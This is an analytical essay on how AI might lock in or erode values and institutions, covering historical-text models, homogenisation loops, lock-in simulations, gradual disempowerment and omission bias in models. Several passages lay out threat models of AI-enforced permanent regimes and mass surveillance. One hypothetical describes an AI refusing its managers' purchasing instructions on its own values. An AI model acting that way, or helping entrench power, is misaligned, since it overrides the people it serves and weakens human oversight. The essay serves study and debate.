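Published text is a poor sample of any society. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* found that the characters Talkie produces are mostly well-off, literate professionals, with a surprising number from London. Almost 98% of Luo and colleagues' text comes from one collection of digitised books at Harvard. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, repeats a warning that models trained on historical text also reflect which documents survived, which of those libraries scanned, and which languages dominated. *Chronologic* (2026) adds that a model trained on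 a period's texts may not capture how the people who wrote them thought.

Still, models clearly pick up prejudice from the text they are trained on. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish writing from before 1918. Given a period phrase about "the Jewish question" in Galicia, the smaller model continued with a hostile stereotype, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger model wrote in the style of a population study and made up the numbers. Given a neutral opening, the larger model produced an ordinary birth notice. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a model trained on classical Chinese, likewise warns that the model repeats its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank.

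These models also contain traces of the present. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War because the filters missed some modern documents. Levine and colleagues first taught it to converse using etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks, but then used Claude to judge its answers, and a smaller version began to answer in modern bulleted lists. Talkie may therefore make 1930 seem more like today than it was. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid modern style by limiting each training answer to words from the old source passage and a short list of common words.

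### How AI text changes what people write

Old text can change people's opinions today once they can discuss it with a model. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people in Britain and the United States converse with either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and guess its moral judgements. At first, both groups thought society had valued kindness and honesty more a century ago than it does today. After the conversations, the Talkie group's rating of the past fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, while its rating of the present did not rise. The GPT-5.5 group's rating of the past fell from 5.54 to 5.39.

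In that experiment, people were deliberately studying the model's views, but AI can also change how people write when they want only help with the writing. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had 118 Indians and Americans write about topics such as food and festivals. With AI suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that writers who received story ideas from AI wrote stories that readers rated more highly but that were more alike.

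If people then publish what they have written, it can become training text for the next model. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes a continuous loop in which users' choices train models, which shape users' later preferences. In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (2026), Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani worry that the loop could erode the differences in language and reasoning that help groups solve problems. USC Dornsife reports that model outputs tend to favour individual freedom and fairness over tradition, authority and community, so the loop may also spread one set of values.

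Narrowing can begin before any retraining. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes a study in which one AI system drew a picture from a description and another described the picture, in a repeating loop. The results became generic even though neither system learned anything. But there was no artist or editor to reject dull pictures, as there normally would be.

*Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) describes a second kind of decline, in which people leave more of their thinking to AI and write less that is new, so later models have poorer text to learn from. People and models could then get stuck at a low level of variety. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) argues that this would slow cultural progress, because improvement depends on having different ideas to choose from. Both papers theorize about how the loop could develop, but neither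 measures it.

Shalizi (2026), in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, gives a reason not to treat every generic sentence as a loss. Human culture is itself fairly formulaic. People have always relied on stock phrases, plots and forms of argument, and Shalizi regards generative AI as a mechanised version of these traditions. A condolence letter doesn't need an original structure. Losing originality is more serious in science or moral argument, where an unusual idea may turn out to be right.

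### Simulations of value lock-in

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, show how such a loop could lead a whole population to a false belief. In their model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each has some evidence, and each also consults an AI that has learned from everyone's opinions. Suppose someone tells the AI a hunch, and the AI later repeats it as its own view. The person counts this as a second opinion and becomes more confident, and the AI then learns from that confidence. The group settles on a false answer if:

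(number of users) × (AI's trust in each user) × (each user's trust in the AI) > 1

With 100 users, lock-in happens once the users' trust in the AI and the AI's trust in each user both exceed 0.1, where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. For an AI with millions of users, the result depends on how the AI combines their opinions. If its trust in each user stayed the same however many there were, lock-in looks almost inevitable. If it instead gave all its users together a weight of 0.5, lock-in would require each user to trust the AI more than twice as much as themselves. Fact-checking and other evidence from outside the loop would also work against lock-in.

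Qiu and colleagues then used a small language model to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority that could see all their opinions. On one topic, the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions began in two camps but were tightly clustered after 200 rounds. Simulated people may change their opinions more easily than real people do. The researchers also examined real ChatGPT conversations and found that the variety of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed lower, though in other cases it increased. A new version can also attract different users or tasks, so the drops aren't firm evidence that the AI narrowed anyone's thinking.

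Personal assistants could cause a different kind of lock-in, by holding people to their own past values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated people whose circumstances keep changing and whose assistants act on a picture of what they used to value. For one person and a steady rate of change, their equations give:

lag = (1 / *w*) × (1 + *α* / *λ*)

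Here *w* is how quickly the person adapts to new circumstances, *α* is how strongly the assistant pulls them back, and *λ* is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of them. If *w* is 0.05 and the assistant has no pull (*α* = 0), the person lags 20 steps behind events. With *α* and *λ* both at 0.1, the lag doubles to 40 steps. If the assistant then updates five times as fast, the lag falls to 24, and if it updates five times as slowly, the lag rises to 120.

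After a sudden large change, simulated people whose assistants strongly influenced them stayed badly adapted. They kept using those assistants because person and assistant still agreed. This part of the model seems realistic, since people rarely look for a new adviser when the current one agrees with them.

In the model, however, some set of values best fits current circumstances, and people do better as they approach it. If a society were becoming more cruel, an assistant that kept reminding people of their earlier values might do some good. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resistance to social change can be a moral necessity, but they count it as a loss when they measure success.

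### How far people actually move

All these loops depend on how much AI changes people's minds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) reported an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

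The difference matters because small effects compound slowly. Suppose 60% of people hold a view, and AI exaggerates that majority to 69% in the text it produces (the result of squaring the probabilities, as in the earlier cage example). If each generation of AI moves the public 1% of the way towards its own output, and the next model learns from the new balance of opinion, support reaches only 61% after ten generations. If the public moves 20% of the way each time, support reaches 86%.

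The experiment is therefore good evidence that passing remarks do not rapidly shift political opinions. It is weaker evidence about matters where people have no settled view, such as which phrase to use or which festival to mention as an example. People are also likely to ask AI directly for advice about politics and morals, and those conversations may be closer to the open condition than to the covert one.

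People can also notice the influence and resist it. Jedlička complains that accounts of gradual decline under AI include the feedback that worsens the decline but ignore the feedback that limits it. In a small example from academic writing, "delve" became much more common after ChatGPT appeared, but Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that its use dropped soon after people pointed this out in early 2024. "Significant", another word ChatGPT favours, kept spreading. Perhaps conspicuous habits are easier to resist, in which case shared assumptions would be harder to resist than odd words.

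### Reflecting people's values or improving on them

Talkie is a good argument for improving on current values. If engineers in 1930 had built a capable AI and made it faithful to the writing of their time, it would have told users that interracial marriages fail. Children would have grown up with that advice, and some would have repeated it in text used to train the next model. People today presumably have moral blind spots too. *Bounded Morality* (2026) argues that human moral judgement is limited by what people can know and think through, so an AI that imitates it risks copying those limits.

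Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, add that people's immediate reactions are a poor guide even to what they want. People say they value accuracy and honesty, but they often rate an answer higher when it agrees with them. Kazeev and Phan would therefore train every AI to be competent, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the law. A model could write a persuasive sales pitch but couldn't invent a customer's testimonial, even if everyone in the trade did. Above this minimum, it could adapt to different cultures and legitimate differences in values. They think developers can check most of the minimum without asking what people approve of, for instance by scoring a model's forecasts against what happened.

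On the other side, somebody has to decide what counts as an improvement, and at present that would be a few companies that most of the world's people can't vote out. People who believed they were improving society have been badly wrong before. In 1930 many educated Americans regarded forced sterilisation as progress, and the Supreme Court had upheld it in 1927. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* points out that people create new values and goals, while technologies such as print pass them on and organise them. If AI is the same kind of technology as print, it has no moral insight of its own that would justify overruling its users.

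Supporters of reflecting human values don't all want the same thing. Kazeev and Phan describe three versions: a model could present the range of reasonable views, give each view as often as the population holds it, or let each user choose a perspective. All three at least keep minority opinions available, which matters because moral reform usually starts with a minority.

Lawfulness is the weakest part of Kazeev and Phan's minimum. Many American states banned interracial marriage in 1930, and an AI that refused to help people evade the law would have helped enforce those bans. Kazeev and Phan accept that some laws are unjust and treat them as a separate problem. Their demand for accuracy is stronger. Talkie's claim that interracial marriages fail is partly a claim of fact, and an AI that had to check it against evidence might have dropped it.

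An AI that reflected people's values would also have to choose between what shoppers say about caged hens and what they buy. It would need to keep up with changing opinions, or it would become the slow assistant in Tomašev and colleagues' model.

A reasonable compromise is for AI models to improve on people where there is an outside test, as there is for facts and to some extent for honesty, and to present a range of views where there isn't. Evidence can help settle whether a caged hen suffers, but not how much her suffering should count against cheaper eggs. Developers would still have to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, and in 1930 they would probably have left out the case for accepting same-sex relationships.

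## What changes for every channel when AI systems decide

A model's values have more effect once people let it make decisions instead of only asking it questions. AI companies have gone further than most in letting models decide, because they use their current models to build the next ones. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, as Campbell reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). The share in February was under 1%. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

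People still make many of the important choices. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude is also getting better at deciding what to do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of how well Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research, compared with a human researcher. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% by April 2026.

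METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's work from August to October 2026. According to Globaia, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and attributes about 80% of the speedup to AI. But the AI mostly assists researchers and can't yet make major contributions to model training by itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise acknowledges that no AI can yet develop its own successor without people. Arguments about a world in which AI makes most decisions are therefore still predictions.

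### How AI could remove the usual causes of change

The main argument that AI could preserve present conditions comes from Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*. In the past, regimes changed because outsiders invaded, leaders died, new technology favoured different values, insiders rebelled, or successors drifted from the founders' aims. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could help remove each of these causes.

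Outsiders can end a regime by invading it, as they did with Hitler's supposed thousand-year Reich after 12 years. They can also unsettle a regime by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. A world government would have no outsiders, though setting one up is a political problem that AI might not solve.

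The evidence is mixed on how much political change depends on rulers dying. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most dictators fall in other ways. An AI ruler that never died would gain little unless it was also safe from these other ways of losing power.

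New technology has often favoured new values. Farming, for example, brought people together in larger groups, where hierarchy was more useful. This source of change would end once nothing important was left to invent. It could end earlier if one coalition became so strong that no invention would let a rival catch up.

Many rebellions succeed because soldiers or police join in or stand aside. AI systems that fully shared the regime's goals would do neither, and they could also watch everyone else. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware that, by Finnveden and colleagues' estimate, probably computes at least as fast as a human brain. Using that hardware to watch one person constantly would cost about $88,000 a year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the cost of running a given AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, watching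 one person would cost less than $90 a year after five years.

### Copying without drift

Drift affects every channel that depends on copying. Suppose a condition passes through 20 handovers, from one official, text or model to the next. If each handover preserves 95% of it, 36% is left after the last one. At 99% per handover, 82% is left, and at 99.9%, 98% is left. AI models replace one another much faster than human generations do, so conditions will fade sooner unless AI copies them much more faithfully.

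Computers can copy stored data almost perfectly. The simplest way to correct errors is to keep several copies and use the value that most of them share. If each copy of a single bit has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. This works only if the errors are independent, so an institution would keep its copies in many places so that one earthquake couldn't destroy them all.

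Writing preserves words fairly well, but it leaves out most of what the writer thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology, but an institution with AGI could ask a stored AI that had spent years learning exactly what the founders wanted.

Perfect storage doesn't guarantee stable behaviour, because an AI that acts in the world has to learn, and what it learns might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues propose resetting as the main remedy. For an important decision, the institution would start a fresh copy of the original AI, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. Each ruling would then be one step from the original instead of 20, so even with 95% fidelity per step, 95% would be preserved instead of 36%. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving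 that to the Supreme Court.

The ghosts would need a lot of explanation before they could rule on a dispute about data centres, and whoever briefed them could influence the ruling. To guard against this, the institution could brief several copies separately, give them the arguments in different orders, and distrust any verdict that depended on the order. It could also show a fresh copy a fair summary of what an experienced AI had come to believe. If the fresh copy was sure the new belief broke one of its basic rules, the institution would treat the belief as drift.

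This last test can't distinguish corruption from moral progress. Talkie, the model trained on pre-1931 text, would presumably reject a later model's approval of interracial marriage. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could suppress changes that come from reflection as well as changes nobody wants. An extremely cautious institution could even halt philosophy, or all technological progress, to avoid questions its founders hadn't answered.

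Finnveden and colleagues claim that all this is feasible, not that it is likely. They also assume that somebody solves the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. They think this is achievable with enough time and effort, partly because a dominant institution could make do with human-level AI and wouldn't have to compete against unaligned systems. They expect misaligned AI to end up in charge if developers fail. They are more confident that an institution could store its values and defeat its rivals than that it could keep its AI loyal.

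Few existing conditions would get this much protection. A government might pay for it to preserve a constitution, but probably nobody would pay for it to preserve a pledge about eggs. Still, Finnveden and colleagues think values might stabilise without deliberate effort if technology stopped changing, people stopped dying, and anyone could cheaply build AI that was loyal to any goal and equally effective whatever the goal.

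The same tools could preserve agreements between rivals. Two countries could design AI systems to enforce a treaty if each could verify that the other's military AI would obey it. A similar arrangement might help a new regime make a more credible promise to compensate the rulers it displaces.

### Extending control a little at a time

A ruler wouldn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can probably keep power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then uses those 20 to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

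Whether a government can last indefinitely depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. If each period is twice as long as the one before and the government has a 90% chance of surviving each one, it has a 73% chance of lasting 70 years and a 48% chance of lasting 1,270 years, and it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk instead halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely.

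MacAskill suggests the US Constitution, which has already helped liberal values to last, as a possible example. If the United States builds superintelligent AI first, and AI then enforces institutions based on those values, the founders will have influenced the far future even though they had no such technology. On this view, a present condition only needs to survive until somebody has both the means and the wish to make it permanent. But the AI would probably enforce the Constitution as people understood it then, so the politics of that decade could matter more than what the founders wrote.

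Leaders would have practical reasons to start making society more stable. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AI could speed up wars and shifts of power so much that leaders would need more stability just to stay safe during their own lifetimes. Once they had set up surveillance and continuous checks on essential AI systems, further stability might take little extra effort.

### Slow institutions in a fast economy

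Speed would matter even if nobody tried to lock anything in. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI is likely to drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. People and institutions wouldn't speed up as much, so they would slow down relative to technology. If everything since 1925 had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare the effect to a century of normal technological progress in which people were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

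If AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade, a law that takes ten years to repeal would stay in force throughout. It would be less likely to fit the new conditions, and it might no longer bind anyone if whatever it governed had disappeared. AI could shorten some of the delays in changing rules, but others come from fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has to announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance.

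Genewein and colleagues think society could go through a series of transformative changes, not just one when AI reaches human level. A condition with a 70% chance of surviving each of five such changes has only a 17% chance of surviving all five.

### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect that much of the present order will not last, even if nobody repeals it, whereas the lock-in argument suggests that AI could preserve almost anything its controllers chose. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's work, taxes and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter even more. It is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

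Governments that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which live on oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can pay the army and the elite to stay loyal. AI could put every government in a similar position. Suppose a government raises $60 of every $100 in revenue by taxing wages. A crackdown that cuts wages by a tenth costs it $6. If AI does most of the work and wage taxes supply only $2, the same crackdown costs it 20 cents.

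Some rights would then remain in law but have no effect. Workers might keep a legal right to strike that still bound employers, but it would make no difference once employers had stopped needing workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar of democracy. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law was.

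States may keep mass education and broad voting rights because they need capable and cooperative citizens, even though these rights look like inheritances from past reformers. If that continuing need is the cause, their long survival is weak evidence that law and habit could preserve them without it.

Culture has had a similar limit, because an ideology that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology without healthy human followers.

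Competition pushes organisations to hand decisions to AI even if nobody wants the result. If AI makes better and faster decisions, a firm that insists on human approval will lose business to one that doesn't. People also have less reason to train for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes the handover harder to avoid. Repairing one institution can put more strain on another. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone from the proceeds, people depend more on a state that depends less on them.

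### Would everyone lose control?

Tom Davidson gives the main reply in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own property. If AI systems earn nothing, everything they produce goes to their owners. If they earn wages, competition from new copies could push those wages down to the cost of running an AI, and governments could tax them in any case. Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated among a small number of owners, executives and officials, but he doesn't expect humans to lose it altogether.

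Davidson also doubts that this group would let competition ruin it. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and there would be few enough leaders to make a deal. Davidson guesses that either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power despite aligned AI. Handing decisions to AI isn't always bad either, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI could serve their interests better than they do.

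This is a good reply to the claim that all humans would lose influence, but Davidson concedes most of what matters for existing rights and customs. The great majority of people who rely on them don't own AI companies, and Davidson agrees that states would have less reason to look after those people. One of Davidson's suggestions is to give everyone some capital, require them by law to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new state decision every year, though the state would still have to protect their property.

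Davidson also presents a stronger version of the opposing case. In this scenario, about 20 leading companies and several rival blocs use AI that is profitable but somewhat misaligned. People who benefit from it adopt beliefs that excuse its faults, and companies stop selling AI that tells customers unwelcome truths. Countries can't make a deal because each refuses to let another's AI inspect its systems before that AI has been inspected. Davidson finds this scenario more convincing than expected, but still unlikely.

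The two sides partly disagree about what aligned AI would do. Kulveit and colleagues think society could drift away from human interests even if each AI did what its user asked, because competition gives users reasons to ask for things that leave everyone worse off. Davidson imagines AI that also warns people about their long-term interests. Developers could build AI that does what users ask without giving such warnings, and customers might prefer it.

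Davidson suggests leaving much of the work until later, since people will understand a gradual problem better as it develops and will have AI to help them. *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches* lists the hope that future AI will deal with the problem as one way researchers avoid thinking about it. Waiting is riskier than usual here because people could lose the bargaining power they would need later.

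Jedlička objects that scenarios of gradual decline leave out organised resistance. People react to what they expect, and those reactions can change events, just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI, before the AI arrives. American votes against data centres show that such resistance is possible. But strikes and elections are most effective while institutions still need workers and voters, so resistance would probably have to come early to succeed.

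### Do models prefer to leave things alone?

If models favoured inaction more than people do, their decisions would tend to protect existing conditions of every kind. Even a slight preference could matter when a proposal needs many approvals. If it needs ten separate approvals, lowering the chance of each from 95% to 90% reduces the proposal's chance of success from about 60% to about 35%.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models for omission bias, a preference for doing nothing whatever the result. It used 218 moral dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a badly injured deer is suffering. A friend will kill it only if you ask in the first version, and will kill it unless you step in in the second. Someone with a settled view about the deer should act in one version and not in the other. A model that chooses inaction both times leaves the deer alive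 in the first version and lets the friend kill it in the second.

| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

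Random answers would produce equal numbers in the first two columns, so seven of the eight models leaned towards inaction and one, Gemini-2.0-flash, leaned towards action. In the three families with two sizes, the larger model (the one with the higher number before the B) leaned less towards inaction.

These rates are higher than they would be for moral dilemmas in general. Lee and colleagues had a model answer each dilemma from five philosophical viewpoints and kept only the dilemmas on which those viewpoints clearly conflicted. Omission bias averaged about 30% on these, but about 17% on a random sample of all the valid dilemmas. Prompts that encouraged a model to consider moral principles before answering reduced the bias, though the model sometimes favoured action instead.

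The comparison with people comes from an earlier study by Cheung and colleagues (2025), which found a stronger omission bias in models than in people but used only 13 dilemmas.

Some of these results may also have a simpler explanation. In Lee and colleagues' test, inaction always means answering "no". Braun (2025) found in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* that models tend to answer "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement, whereas people tend to agree. A model with that tendency would appear to have omission bias even if its answers didn't depend on whether anyone acted. The tendency might also help explain why Grok and Mistral voted "no" about equally often on progressive and conservative proposals in the Swiss referendum test. To separate the two explanations, researchers could word some questions so that "yes" means inaction, for instance by asking whether to let the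 friend go ahead.

Even trivial changes of format can affect models' moral judgements. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to whether the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)".

Status quo bias is a preference for whichever option is presented as the current one. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), GPT models reproduced people's status quo bias when told to act like people, and exaggerated it when told to be biased. This shows that the models could imitate the bias, but not that they would have it when doing a job without such instructions.

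A preference that a model copies from people may also be shallow. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), models tended to choose payment in the currency that people prefer, but less often as that choice became more costly. Only 17% chose it when it halved the expected payoff. If status quo bias behaves the same way, it will protect old arrangements mainly where there is little to gain from changing them.

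There is fair evidence that some models tend towards inaction in moral dilemmas, but only weak evidence that they do so more than people. This tendency also seems to shrink as models get larger, so it can't be relied on to preserve much once very capable AI makes the decisions.

### Three kinds of decision-maker

What an AI preserves also depends on what guides its decisions. It may follow instructions, act on its own values, or do whatever competition rewards. Real systems mix these, but it helps to consider them separately. Suppose an AI buys eggs for a restaurant chain that once made a cage-free pledge.

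If the AI only follows instructions, it will buy cage-free eggs until the managers tell it to stop. It won't let the pledge lapse by oversight, as a purchasing department might. Such an AI preserves the power of whoever gives the orders, and preserves other things only if that person wants them. When someone new takes over, the AI will follow their instructions just as closely.

An AI that itself cares about hens might object to breaking the pledge, or refuse to buy other eggs. It could carry a value forward after everyone who originally held it had died or lost power, even if the value was mistaken. MacAskill worries about this because moral progress may depend on new generations who don't fully share their parents' views. If people could choose the values of their successors, whether AI systems or children, they might end that progress.

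Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution with complicated goals might prefer AI systems that defer to a central interpreter. Those systems could ask the interpreter what to do in unforeseen cases, whereas systems that each held the goals separately might come to disagree and end up in conflict. But an error or a takeover at the centre would affect all the systems that defer to it.

Competition could override both instructions and values. If rival chains buy cheaper eggs and customers don't mind, the managers may replace their buyer with an AI that chooses only by cost, or the chain may go out of business. An economy shaped by this competition preserves whatever is profitable. It would keep cages if they were still the cheapest way to produce eggs, and would keep the pledge only if laws or customers made it expensive to break.

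However, competition might not eliminate every unprofitable value. Finnveden and colleagues consider it possible that AI systems with very different final goals will be equally good at gaining money and power, since both are useful for almost any goal. An AI that cared about hens could run the most profitable business possible and then spend the profits on hens. This helps preserve values about how to use wealth, but it does much less for values that restrict how people may earn it, which include the cage-free pledge and most rules that protect workers and the public.
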